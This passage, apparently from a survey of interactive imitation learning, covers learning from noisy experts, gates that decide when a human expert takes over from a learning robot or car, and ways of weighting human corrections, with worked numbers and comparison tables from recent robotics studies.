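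π_η(a|s) = (1 − η)·π*(a|s) + η·ν(a|s),

where π* is the clean expert, η is the noise rate, and ν describes which actions the noise produces. Their first results assume that the policy class contains π* and that the learner knows η and ν.

A learner can efficiently copy the noisy expert from recordings alone, but not the clean one. The recordings may rarely show the end of a faultless run, as in Sekhari and colleagues' result for a more specific kind of noisy expert. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed to copy the clean expert can grow like (1 − η)^−H, even if that expert is deterministic and the learner knows exactly how the noise works.

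An interactive learner does better because a wrong answer from the expert corrupts only one example, and the episode continues with the learner's own action. NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) uses this. Like STAGGER, it acts with a weighted mixture of all the policies and returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round. But it queries the expert for an action in every state of the episode. To update the weights, it adds the known noise to each policy, calculates the probability that the noisy policy gives to each of the expert's answers, and multiplies the policy's weight by the geometric mean of these probabilities.

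Adding noise to the candidates makes the comparison fair, because a candidate that always chooses the right action shouldn't lose all its weight when the expert makes one mistake.

The number of rounds NAIL needs grows as H²·log|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²), where ε is the squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert's episodes. If the clean expert is deterministic, a variant called NAILGUN doesn't need to know η or ν, and its bound doesn't depend on the horizon. It needs an upper limit α on the noise rate and a limit ρ on how often the noise picks any particular action, with

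α(1 + ρ) < 1.

Under this condition, the noisy expert's most likely action is always the right one. The right action has probability at least 1 − α and each wrong action has probability at most αρ, which the condition makes smaller than 1 − α.

With η = α = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, the bounds are the following multiples of log|Π|:

| Clean expert | Method | 50 decisions | 100 decisions |
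|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Passive | 214,000 recordings | 42 million recordings |
| Any | NAIL | 309,000 rounds | 1.2 million rounds |
| Deterministic | Passive | 2,400 recordings | 465,000 recordings |
| Deterministic | NAILGUN | 13 rounds | 13 rounds |

NAIL's worst-case bound is no better than the passive one at 50 decisions but about 34 times smaller at 100. A noisy recording can be useful if the expert recovers from its mistakes, just as the deliberate noise in DART is useful.

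### Noisy addition and word problems

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on small language models that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running sum after each number. The noisy teacher replaced each running sum with a random digit 20 percent of the time. After the first wrong sum, all its later answers were random. Only about 1 in 340 of its solutions had no wrong sum.

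Behavior cloning learned nothing, even from more than a million of these solutions. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the student draws its tokens at random from its own probabilities, also failed. Two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. They replaced the weighted mixture with ordinary network training and had the student always write its most probable token.

This difference mattered because the teacher's answers also became random after any wrong sum by the *student*. A student that draws tokens at random soon makes such an error, and the teacher can't help it for the rest of the solution. The student therefore needed both interaction and a way to stay in states where the teacher's answers were informative. With a noise-free teacher, most methods worked and behavior cloning learned fastest. In some tests with shorter sums or less noise, a little noise even helped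 cloning.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. For the noisy version, the researchers raised the teacher's sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which makes improbable tokens much more likely, and the teacher's accuracy fell from 59.9 percent to zero.

With the clean teacher, all the interactive methods did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40 percent accuracy. The student was probably too small to copy the teacher exactly, so misspecification may explain their advantage. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation ended at or near zero, below the student's initial 9.1 percent. According to the paper's main text, only one version of NAIL remained effective, but according to its appendix, both exceeded the initial accuracy.

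A student can learn from a teacher that gets every problem wrong when sampled at a high temperature, because raising the temperature doesn't change which token is most probable. The right token can still be the most probable one at each step, even though the teacher almost never samples a whole solution without a mistake.

### The expert's own shortfall

An expert's random mistakes can cancel out because the expert gives different answers when asked about the same state again, but systematic mistakes don't. If a driver always takes one bend too fast, asking about that bend 1,000 times produces 1,000 speeds that are too high, and letting the learner drive to the bend first doesn't change them.

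The condition for NAILGUN excludes this case because the expert's most likely action in the bend is wrong. Sriraman and colleagues point out that without such a condition, it may be impossible to identify the clean expert. The driver could be a good one whose mistakes always happen in this bend, or one who considers the speed correct. Both would give the same answers, so the learner cannot tell them apart from recordings or by asking questions.

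Corrections can therefore close the optimality gap, but they can't by themselves remove the expert's shortfall. A learner may happen to avoid some of the expert's mistakes, for example because its policy class can't represent them, but it can't tell from the expert's answers which of them are mistakes.

Finding out requires other evidence, such as a second expert with different habits or the points themselves. AggreVaTe's recorded costs provide some of it. If braking earlier in the bend loses fewer points than following the expert, AggreVaTe can learn to brake earlier. DAgger can't, because it records only what the expert would do.

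## Deciding when to ask for help

Corrections depend on noticing the mistakes. Unless an expert checks every decision, as in the halving argument, an engineer has to choose a gate, which decides when the expert steps in. A person can watch the learner and take over, the learner can ask for help, or a separate program can monitor the learner and call someone.

### Useful requests and false alarms

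Suppose the lane-keeping car passes through 1,000 states and acts wrongly in 20 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of the mistakes flags 18. If it also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 980 states, it flags another 49. The expert gets 67 requests, and nearly three in four are false alarms despite the low false-alarm rate, because correct actions are much more common than mistakes.

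| How the engineer picks states | Requests | Mistakes found | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that catches 90%, with 5% false alarms | 67 | 18 | 2 |
| Stricter threshold that catches 60%, with 1% false alarms | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| 67 states at random | 67 | 1.3 on average | 18.7 on average |
| Every state, as in DAgger | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |

The first detector finds 6 more mistakes than the stricter threshold but makes about 45 more requests. This is worthwhile only if missing a mistake is worse than making seven or eight extra requests, which is likely next to a cliff but not on a flat field.

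The same detector becomes less useful as the learner improves. Once the 1,000 states contain only 2 mistakes, it still makes about 52 requests, and fewer than 2 of them are useful. The learner makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the expert's workload falls by less than a quarter.

### A person watches

HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, leaves the decision to the expert. Kelly and colleagues write the rule as

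g(x) = 1 if x is not in P, and 0 otherwise,

where g = 1 puts the human in control and P is the set of states the human considers safe. Nobody has to write P down, since it exists only in the driver's judgment. In their test car, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. The recorder stored the driver's actions only between those two moments, so the training data gained whole recoveries but not the driving that had made them necessary.

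The main drawback is that the method requires a person's constant attention. A driver who takes over 5 percent of the time still has to watch the car for the other 95 percent. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't recognize danger and react quickly.

People may also time their takeovers badly. When Liu and colleagues used a human expert in a driving simulator, HG-DAgger did only slightly better than behavior cloning, although it trained on more expert actions than their own method did. They concluded that human timing is unreliable, but the test doesn't show how much timing varies from person to person.

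Takeovers can also help calibrate an automatic gate. The learner in HG-DAgger is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained for the same task, and Kelly and colleagues measured its "doubt" in each state by how much the networks' actions varied. They recorded the doubt whenever the driver took over, then set a threshold τ to the average of the last quarter of these values, because the policy was by then similar to the finished one. In simulation, the learner collided about 12 times as often per meter when it started from states with doubt above τ as when it started from states with doubt below τ. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the policy and left an automatic gate to later work.

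### The learner asks

SafeDAgger gives the learner a second network that predicts when its steering will differ from the expert's. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call a state unsafe if

‖π(s) − π_E(s)‖² > τ.

The second network outputs f(s), the estimated probability that the state is unsafe. The expert has control while f(s) is at least 1/2, and the learner has control otherwise. Only states flagged as unsafe go into the training data. Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. At that threshold, about a fifth of the initial examples counted as unsafe.

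The test used a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. When paired with a newly cloned policy, the gate gave the program control 7 percent of the time on empty roads and 11 percent in traffic, and the car drove perfectly. The second network doesn't need to know how to steer. Judging by the images it flagged, it mostly reacted to other cars and sharp curves.

Control can switch back and forth rapidly if f(s) hovers around 1/2. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) addresses this by changing the rule for returning control to the learner. While the expert is in control, the system can measure the difference between the expert's and learner's actions instead of predicting it. LazyDAgger returns control only when this difference falls below β_R, which is smaller than β_H, the threshold for an unsafe difference. A thermostat avoids constant switching in the same way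 if it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the expert's actions during takeovers, for the same reason DART does.

Hoque and colleagues measure the expert's burden as

B = L·C + D,

where C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time one switch takes, and D is the number of actions the expert performs. Time is in units of one action. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

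A robot used each rule to decide when to ask a person for help while smoothing, aligning and folding a piece of fabric. Over ten trials, SafeDAgger's rule needed 53 switches and 34 human actions, while LazyDAgger's needed 21 switches and 43 actions. LazyDAgger's burden is lower if a switch takes longer than 0.28 actions, which is nearly always true for a person. LazyDAgger also completed eight trials to SafeDAgger's two, because SafeDAgger often gave control back to the robot too early. When the expert is a program and switching takes almost no time, SafeDAgger can have the lower burden. On a simulated four-legged robot, LazyDAgger's burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

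In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the robot didn't ask for help even though its action was far from what the person would have done. The new rule had improved how takeovers ended, but not how well the robot detected mistakes.

### Disagreement, novelty and risk

Other gates use different signals, each of which can be wrong in its own way. Disagreement among an ensemble's networks suggests that the training data don't settle what to do. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the learner act only if

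‖ā(s) − π_E(s)‖² ≤ τ and σ²(s) ≤ χ,

where ā(s) is the ensemble's average action, σ²(s) is its variance, and τ and χ are thresholds. Otherwise the expert acts, and the rule applies again at the next decision. In a pendulum task, the first condition alone let the learner act in dangerous states where it agreed with the expert by chance. The variance condition kept it near states that the expert had already labeled. This gate makes training safer but doesn't save the expert any answers, because the expert either acts or has to supply an action for comparison.

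Disagreement among an ensemble's networks can't reveal a mistake they all make. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows such a confident error in a driving simulator. The car in front suddenly turned right and the human supervisor saw that the learner needed help, but the ensemble's variance stayed below its threshold. In another episode, the variance triggered a request on a curve that the supervisor trusted the learner to handle.

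Networks can also disagree because several actions are good. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, more data won't necessarily make the networks agree. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) therefore measures novelty directly, by a state's distance from those the expert has labeled.

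Asking for help whenever a state is unfamiliar can waste the expert's time. If workers paint a guardrail a new color, the camera image is unfamiliar, but the right steering angle hasn't changed. Asking only in unfamiliar states can also miss familiar ones that are hard. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives examples such as moving a spoon close to a person's mouth, where every demonstration passes through the same place but small errors matter. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that EnsembleDAgger treats familiar states as safe, which is wrong if the expert often has to come close to danger.

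ThriftyDAgger adds an estimate of risk. It learns Q_G(s, a), the probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a and then continues with its own policy, discounted so that later success counts for less. The risk is

Risk(s) = 1 − Q_G(s, π(s)).

This can flag a difficult state that the robot has visited many times, but even a correct warning can come too late. Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second and can brake at 8 meters per second squared, so it needs 25 meters to stop. If a person takes one second to gain control, the car covers another 20 meters before braking starts, for a total of 45 meters. A warning 40 meters before a stationary truck is therefore too late for the person to prevent the crash by braking.

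For choosing corrections, the price of the learner's action in the performance difference lemma is a better guide. AdapMen, the method behind Liu and colleagues' bound for an expert with a takeover threshold, gives the expert control if

V_h^E(s) − Q_h^E(s, π(s)) > p.

The left-hand side is large when the learner is about to drive off a cliff and zero at the bottom, where the risk is highest but no correction helps. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold p so that the two terms of their bound, pH and δεH², are equal. That gives p = δεH, which they update during training from the latest takeover rate δ and error rate ε. With H = 600, δ = 2 percent and ε = 0.1 percent, p is 0.012 points.

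AdapMen repeats this comparison at every decision, so the learner regains control once its action is worse than the expert's by no more than p. The method needs the expert's action every time, and ideally the expert's value function as well. A trained network can supply both, but a human expert would have to steer continuously. If the value function isn't available, AdapMen uses the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, multiplied by the number of decisions left. This substitute doesn't measure how much worse the learner's action is.

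### Setting the threshold

ThriftyDAgger lets the engineer specify how often the robot may ask. The robot requests help if

Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s) > β_h,

where "novelty" is the variance of an ensemble's actions. For a budget of 1 percent of decisions, the method sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of its signal over the states the robot has visited. Control returns when the robot's action is close to the human's and the risk is below the median for those states. On a simulated task in which a robot arm had to place a ring over a peg, novelty triggered a request at 1.15 percent of decisions and risk at 0.79 percent.

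ThriftyDAgger had fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger (0.88 per successful training episode compared with 1.49), but they were longer, and the human performed more actions per episode (43.6 compared with 20.3). By LazyDAgger's formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the human less only if a switch takes longer than about 19 actions. The formula leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching, which may be the largest part of the burden.

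A budget fixes the number of requests, but Gao and colleagues point out that their usefulness depends on the accuracy of the underlying estimates. Cai and colleagues also object that a preset request rate doesn't adjust as the learner improves. Their method, AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), starts with several episodes in which a human decides when to take over. It then trains a network to score the human's action −1 and the learner's action +1 wherever the two differ by more than a tolerance. The learner asks for help when its intended action scores above a threshold β, and it regains control when the two actions are within the tolerance.

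As the learner's actions get closer to the human's, fewer of them receive high scores, so it asks for help less often. Training also passes high scores back to earlier states, so the learner can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Cai and colleagues report a 40 percent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues take a statistical approach with CRSAIL (Conformalized Rejection Sampling for Active Imitation Learning). Let s_K(x) be the distance from state x to the K-th nearest state that the expert has labeled. CRSAIL requests an answer if

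s_K(x) > R.

To set R, the engineer runs the initial cloned policy without asking the expert for help, calculates this distance for each of the N states the policy visits, and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. R is the distance in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the intended share of states that trigger a request. With 999 states and α = 5 percent, R is the 950th smallest distance.

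This is a form of *conformal prediction*, which sets thresholds from past examples. If new states were statistically interchangeable with the calibration states, at most 5 percent would trigger a request on average. Firouzkouhi and colleagues explain that the states aren't strictly interchangeable, because neighboring states in an episode are related and the policy changes during training. Even a valid guarantee would limit only the number of requests, so in the earlier example, 50 requests per 1,000 states could include all 20 mistakes or none.

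The engineer sets R only once. As labeled states accumulate, fewer new states are far from all of them, so requests become less frequent. Firouzkouhi and colleagues found that recalibrating R with each new policy largely removed this benefit, since some states always rank among the most novel.

CRSAIL queries the expert after the episode ends, so the expert doesn't have to take control in a hurry but also can't prevent a crash. On simulated robots, it matched or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96 percent fewer expert answers than DAgger and up to 65 percent fewer than earlier methods with selective querying. Cai and colleagues argue that distance-based gates work poorly on high-dimensional inputs. For example, two camera images can differ in thousands of pixels and still require the same action.

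*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) instead calibrates the learner's uncertainty while the robot is working, using the answers the expert gives when intervening. The robot asks for help when that uncertainty rises. This suits an expert whose behavior changes over time, because a threshold set once from the learner's states wouldn't detect the change.

### A separate monitor

A learner that misunderstands a scene may also misjudge whether it needs help. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) monitors the robot with a separate vision-language model, which interprets camera images and answers questions about them. The robot's policy is also a large pretrained model, which turns images and instructions into movements. At regular intervals, the monitor compares recent images with the initial scene and judges whether the robot needs help.

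Help doesn't always mean a person. If an object has fallen or jammed, the robot first tries a recovery it has already learned. Let d = 1 if the monitor sees a problem, i = 1 if the scene is still intact, and r = 1 if a learned recovery exists and works. The system calls a human if

d = 1 and (i = 1 or r = 0).

If the scene is intact, the robot has only stalled, so the person demonstrates the task. Otherwise, the person demonstrates the recovery. When the robot recovers by itself, the monitor checks that the scene is ready for another attempt before the task policy starts again. After two human interventions in a row, the person demonstrates the whole task so that failures and rescues don't repeat endlessly.

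The monitor outputs only yes or no, so the engineer can't trade missed failures against false alarms simply by moving a threshold. With a detector that outputs a failure score F, the engineer can choose a threshold c and flag a failure when F > c. The paper also cites detectors that predict failures from the policy's internal features, its uncertainty or a learned model of the robot's movements. Recova's monitor often reacts only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable when a robot can stand a fallen tile back up, but not when a car is about to hit a truck.

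On a task that involved drawing a mahjong tile, humans took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. Over the same rounds, the task policy's own successes rose from one in eight to six in seven, which suggests that takeovers fell because the policy improved and not only because the monitor missed more failures. The samples are small, though. Even if the true takeover rate were 35 percent, there would be no takeovers in seven episodes about one time in 20.

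In a later 14-minute session with four robots, human control took up 11 percent of the robots' combined time. For one operator, that is about six minutes, or 44 percent of the session. Even a gate that rarely triggers requests for help can keep one person busy if there are enough robots.

### Requests at equal cost

A gate can need far fewer expert answers than DAgger without choosing its questions well, because many of DAgger's answers are redundant. STAGGER, for example, does well with questions picked at random. A gate should therefore outperform the same number of random requests, or a person choosing when to help with the same amount of human work.

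In 2016, Zhang and Cho compared SafeDAgger's requests with random ones. DAgger collected up to 390,000 states per round, from which they picked 30,000 at random in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third. SafeDAgger used the same numbers of states, all flagged by its second network. Its policy drove perfectly after the third round, while DAgger's improved more slowly. However, the expert program also took over during SafeDAgger's data collection, which kept the car on the road for longer, so the advantage may come partly from those takeovers and not only from better choices of states.

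ThriftyDAgger's strongest result compared with human timing comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger's automatic requests for help, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 when participants had to divide their attention among all three and decide when to step in. Participants also intervened less often with ThriftyDAgger (7.9 times compared with 10.6), performed fewer actions (179 compared with 198), and had time to play a memory game between requests.

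The evidence is weaker for a person watching a single robot. On the ring-and-peg task, ThriftyDAgger's policy later succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, but it had received twice as many human actions per episode. On a physical cable-routing task with similar amounts of human work, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

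The newer results leave the question open. AIM's 40 percent improvement is over another automatic gate, CRSAIL's savings are relative to DAgger and earlier selective methods, and Recova's takeover rates come from one system as it improves. To isolate the value of a gate, an experiment could let one policy drive, record every state it visits, and train two copies of the policy on the same number of expert answers, one using states the gate flagged and the other using states picked at random.

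## Human corrections on robots

When a physical robot needs help, a person has to take control of it while it's moving, usually through a device that isn't in the same position as the robot's arms. A clumsy handover can make the robot drop an object or fill the recording with movements unrelated to the task. The handover also takes time that the person could have spent on ordinary demonstrations.

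### Taking over and handing back

Suppose a robot hand is holding a pen while the operator's gloved hand is open. If the robot copied the glove from the moment of takeover, its fingers would spring open and drop the pen. The recording would also include the operator's attempt to match the two hands' positions, and the learner would copy this as if it were part of the recovery.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, address both problems on a robot with two arms and two 20-joint hands. Their system remembers the robot's positions over the last five seconds. An operator who sees a failure coming picks a moment in this window, and the robot returns to the pose it had then. The operator uses a display to match their own hand to the robot's, then takes over. For the first two seconds, each finger joint receives the command

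(1 − s/2) · (the robot's last command) + (s/2) · (the operator's current command),

where s is the number of seconds since the takeover. After one second, the target is halfway between the two. The recorder stores the operator's own command throughout, so the learner doesn't copy the mixture.

Rewinding the robot to an earlier pose lets the recovery begin before the error has grown, but it doesn't put objects back where they were. Zhu and colleagues couldn't use corrections on one of their five tasks, turning a marker around within one hand, because rewinding the fingers doesn't put a slipped marker back between them.

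A system can also avoid the mismatch by copying changes in position. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026), operators move a pair of leader arms that can't move by themselves to match the robot. At takeover, the software records the positions of both pairs of arms. If the operator then moves a leader arm three centimeters to the left, the robot's gripper moves three centimeters to the left of wherever it was. Recova, the system with a separate monitor, avoids the mismatch more simply by first returning the robot's arms to their home position when the monitor calls for a person. The objects stay where the policy left them, so the person demonstrates how to deal with the disturbed scene, but not how to get out of the arm position in which the policy failed.

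Handing control back to the policy can also cause a jolt, because the policy may plan a movement that doesn't continue the person's. Allshire and colleagues give the policy the last few actions of the correction as a fixed beginning for its next chunk of actions. These actions also show what the person was doing, even when a half-folded box would look the same whether they had started to retry a flap or move on to another.

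However, relying on recent actions can make a robot ignore its camera. In one of the researchers' examples, the robot misses a bottle but continues its previous movement toward the bin as if it were holding the bottle. In their tests, a T-shirt-folding policy finished 5 of 10 trials with four earlier actions as a fixed beginning and 8 of 10 with only one.

### Whole rollouts or interventions only

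A corrected rollout contains stretches where the policy did well, the stretch where it went wrong, and the person's recovery. Training on the whole rollout teaches the policy some of its own mistakes. Training on the interventions alone avoids this but discards the stretches that went well.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-UMI*, compared the two options on folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket. People first demonstrated the tasks with sensor-equipped grippers on their own hands, 393 times for the box and 261 times for the jacket, and software converted their movements into robot movements. An operator then corrected the trained robot until there were 60 successful rollouts per task. The researchers retrained the policy from scratch on all the data and repeated the procedure once. They ran 20 trials per test and scored how much of the task the robot completed. The averages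 for the two tasks were:

| Training data | Before corrections | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations and whole rollouts | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Human demonstrations and interventions only | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| Whole rollouts without human demonstrations | – | – | 73.4% |

Whole rollouts did better, by 3 points after the first round and 10 after the second. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since the interventions are only a portion of each rollout. The researchers also kept only successful rollouts, which limits how much bad behavior the learner could copy.

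Allshire and colleagues found another reason not to train on interventions alone. They recorded their box-folding demonstrations inside a white enclosure but collected the corrections without it. A network trained on both could use the background to decide whether to fold normally or make a recovery movement, much as the cloned driver relied on the dashboard light. Including the rest of each corrected rollout adds examples of normal folding without the enclosure, which makes the background a less reliable cue. In their tests, mixing whole rollouts with interventions worked better than using either alone.

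Recova trains its task policy only on human demonstrations and on attempts that the policy completed without a takeover. If a person has to take over, Recova leaves out everything the policy did in that attempt. This means nobody has to decide where the failure began, but it also discards any good actions the policy took before the failure.

### How much each correction counts

Corrections usually make up a small part of the data, so they may have little effect on the learner if every recorded action counts equally. Allshire and colleagues draw 80 percent of the training examples from earlier rounds, 10 percent from the new interventions and 10 percent from the rest of the new rollouts. Interventions took up about 30 percent of the rollouts in their first round, so a minute of intervention counted 2.3 times as much as a minute of the policy's own behavior. In the second round, interventions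 took up about 15 percent, and the ratio rose to 5.7.

Zhu and colleagues draw half the training examples from the newest corrections. With 50 new corrections and 200 earlier demonstrations, each correction counts about four times as much as a demonstration. But in the next round, a correction becomes part of the older data and loses this extra weight, even if the policy still makes the mistake the correction was meant to fix.

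Both methods treat every moment of an intervention as equally useful, although people hesitate, overshoot and take detours. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, instead weight each stretch of action by how much closer it brings the robot to success:

1. Take a state from every half second of every episode, whether the episode succeeded or failed.
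2. Link each state to the next one in its episode. Also link it to states in other episodes that look similar from all three cameras and have the gripper open or closed in the same way.
3. Find the shortest path along these links from each state to a successful ending. Its length, R, estimates how many more video frames the task needs.
4. Convert R to a progress score, p = 1 − R/R_max, where R_max is close to the largest R in the data.
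5. For each one-second stretch, calculate the change in progress, Δ, and give the stretch the weight

w = 1 + 0.5 · tanh(20Δ).

The weight is zero if Δ is 0.002 or less, or if progress falls by more than 0.03 at any point during the stretch.

Suppose R_max is 900 frames, or 30 seconds. A second of steady work brings the robot 30 frames closer to success, so Δ is 0.033 and the weight is 1.29. If the operator works at half that speed, the weight is 1.16. A second of hesitation gets a weight of zero. The nonzero weights lie between about 1.02 and 1.5, so the method works mainly as a filter.

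Li and colleagues tested it on inserting a mock graphics card into a computer's motherboard. The initial policy, trained on 125 demonstrations, never succeeded. They then collected about 120 rollouts per round, with a person taking over when necessary. Success rates after each round were:

| Weighting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action counts equally | 8% | 17% | 63% |
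| Weighted by progress | 14% | 67% | 92% |

With a different pretrained model, the rates after three rounds were 55 and 93 percent. But the version with equal weights also copied what the policy did in failed rollouts. A fairer test would compare the progress scores with a simple rule that drops the policy's part of any attempt that needed a takeover, as Recova does. The scores can also be wrong if two states look alike but the robot can't get from one to the other, because the scores are then based on a shortcut that doesn't exist.

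### Before and after corrections

Allshire and colleagues began with a policy that had trained on thousands of hours of varied tasks, including box folding, but still couldn't fold a cardboard box. They collected another ten hours of box-folding demonstrations under stricter instructions, so that different operators would fold the box in similar ways. After training on these, the policy still scored only 24 percent. Most of its remaining problems were with small adjustments, such as straightening a flap before closing it. They then ran two rounds of corrections, each with 1 to 1.5 hours of rollouts, and describe these interventions as crucial to the final policy's good performance.

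The corrected rollouts totaled two to three hours, and people were in control for roughly half an hour of that. The researchers thought more demonstrations would probably have helped too, but collecting them for every difficult task would be too expensive. They didn't train another policy on two to three more hours of demonstrations, so their result shows that corrections can rescue a weak policy, but not that corrections were the best use of the operators' time. The policy also trained for another 75,000 steps in each round, which may have contributed to the improvement.

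The Recova experiments of Liu and colleagues have the same limitation. They tested each version of the policy in 20 trials on each of four tasks:

| Policy | Pencil box | Stacking rings | Drawing a tile | Discarding a tile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After corrections | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| With recovery skills as well | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

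The corrections raised the number of successes from 19 to 62 out of 80 trials, far more than chance would explain. The recovery skills come from a second policy that learns only to repair the scene, for example by pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of its peg. These skills added another eight successes, too few to be sure of the gain's true size. They helped most with the rings and the pencil box, where one misplaced object blocks all the remaining steps.

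It isn't clear how much of the first improvement came from correcting mistakes. Recova first trains its policies in a simulated copy of the workstation, and its later training data mix recoveries with complete human demonstrations and the robot's own successes. Ordinary demonstrations on the real robot might have closed much of the gap between simulation and reality.

A similar objection applies to Pixel-UMI. The human demonstrations recorded how the hands moved but not how hard they pressed. When a person pushes a cardboard flap against a surface, the recording shows only that the hand stopped there. A robot may need a target position beyond the surface to press with the same force. The corrected rollouts were the first training data for these tasks that contained real robot commands, so they would have supplied information about how hard to press even if the policy had made no mistakes.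 Testing this would require robot demonstrations made without the policy's help. Liu, Tao and colleagues point out that such demonstrations are often hard to collect for these tasks, which is itself an advantage of corrections.

### Equal episodes, unequal hours

In a fair comparison, the passive learner would get as much extra human time as the corrected one. Most of the robot studies gave it no extra data, but Zhu and colleagues and *SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave it as many extra episodes as the corrected learner.

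| Study | What the corrected policy competed with | Extra human time for a passive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Allshire and colleagues | The policy before corrections | None |
| Liu and colleagues (Pixel-UMI) | Other ways of using the same rollouts | None |
| Liu and colleagues (Recova) | The policy before corrections | None |
| Li and colleagues | Other ways of weighting corrected rollouts | None |
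| Zhu and colleagues | The same number of extra demonstrations | About half |
| Xu and colleagues | The same number of extra demonstrations | Probably about half on one task |

Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 demonstrations take 2.0 hours and 100 corrections take 3.9, because someone has to watch each attempt until the robot needs help. They started with 200 demonstrations per task. Across the four tasks that allowed takeovers, adding corrections gave higher success rates than adding the same number of demonstrations. In the task of passing a marker from one hand to the other, the success rate rose from 10 percent to 65 percent after 50 corrections and 70 percent after 100.

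These results also allow a rough comparison at equal collection time. If the advantage held for the marker task individually, 100 extra demonstrations led to a success rate below 70 percent, which means at most 65 percent because each policy had 20 trials. Fifty corrections reached 65 percent, and both sets of data took about two hours to collect. Under that assumption, corrections did at least as well per hour on this task, but the result doesn't show that they did better.

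Later corrections brought much smaller gains. After a total of 9.7 hours of data collection, the policy trained on demonstrations and corrections succeeded only about 75 percent of the time. The researchers reached 100 percent in the same total time by stopping after 100 corrections and switching to reinforcement learning. The robot then practiced on its own, while a person reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure, which took only 1.2 hours of work per 100 attempts. However, reinforcement learning had little effect when the starting policy succeeded less than about 20 percent of the time, so on this task the corrections may have been needed for practice to help.

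SteerUMI collects its data without a robot. An operator performs the task with handheld grippers fitted with cameras, while a remote computer predicts what the policy would do in the same situation. When the prediction differs too much from what the operator does, the system marks the place and keeps the rest of the episode for training. A headset shows the operator the policy's predicted movements and the places where it disagreed with people before. The recordings are demonstrations concentrated on the policy's weak points. They aren't strictly corrections, because the operator's actions, rather than the policy's, determine which states are recorded.

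Xu and colleagues compared SteerUMI with ordinary handheld demonstrations on five two-armed tasks, giving each method the same number of episodes per round. SteerUMI's final score was higher on every task, by an average of 19.9 points out of 100. On folding towels, ordinary demonstrations raised the score from 51 to 64, while SteerUMI raised it to 95. On folding clothes, ordinary demonstrations lowered the score from 83 to 78, while SteerUMI raised it to 100.

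But SteerUMI counts only episodes in which the person and the policy disagree. On stacking cubes, about half of the attempts met this condition, so each round of 100 usable episodes took 200 attempts of 30 seconds, or 100 minutes. If an ordinary demonstration also takes 30 seconds, each of the passive learner's rounds took 50 minutes. On this estimate, after about 200 minutes the passive learner had finished four rounds and scored 79, while SteerUMI had finished two and scored 74, so SteerUMI had no advantage at that point. SteerUMI reached 94 after four rounds, but the passive learner wasn't tested with the extra 200 minutes. For folding clothes, more time would be less likely to help the passive learner, since ordinary demonstrations weren't improving the policy at all.

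The same task provides a timed comparison between SteerUMI and corrections on a real robot. HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over, needed 150 minutes for each 100 episodes. It scored 84 after one round and 88 after three, compared with 66 and 85 for SteerUMI. Each real correction therefore raised the score more at first, probably because it started from a state the policy had actually reached. With a fourth round, SteerUMI reached 94 after 410 minutes in total, including setup, while HG-DAgger had reached 88 after 460. Corrections on the robot improved the policy faster per episode but took more time, so either method could score higher depending on when collection stops.

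The older study by Laskey and colleagues also compared equal numbers of episodes, and found that students trained a robot arm better by demonstrating the task than by correcting its attempts. However, those students couldn't control the robot while giving corrections, whereas in most newer systems the person moves the robot and sees the effect immediately. The result is therefore more a warning about how people give corrections than evidence against takeovers.

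### Human error in corrections

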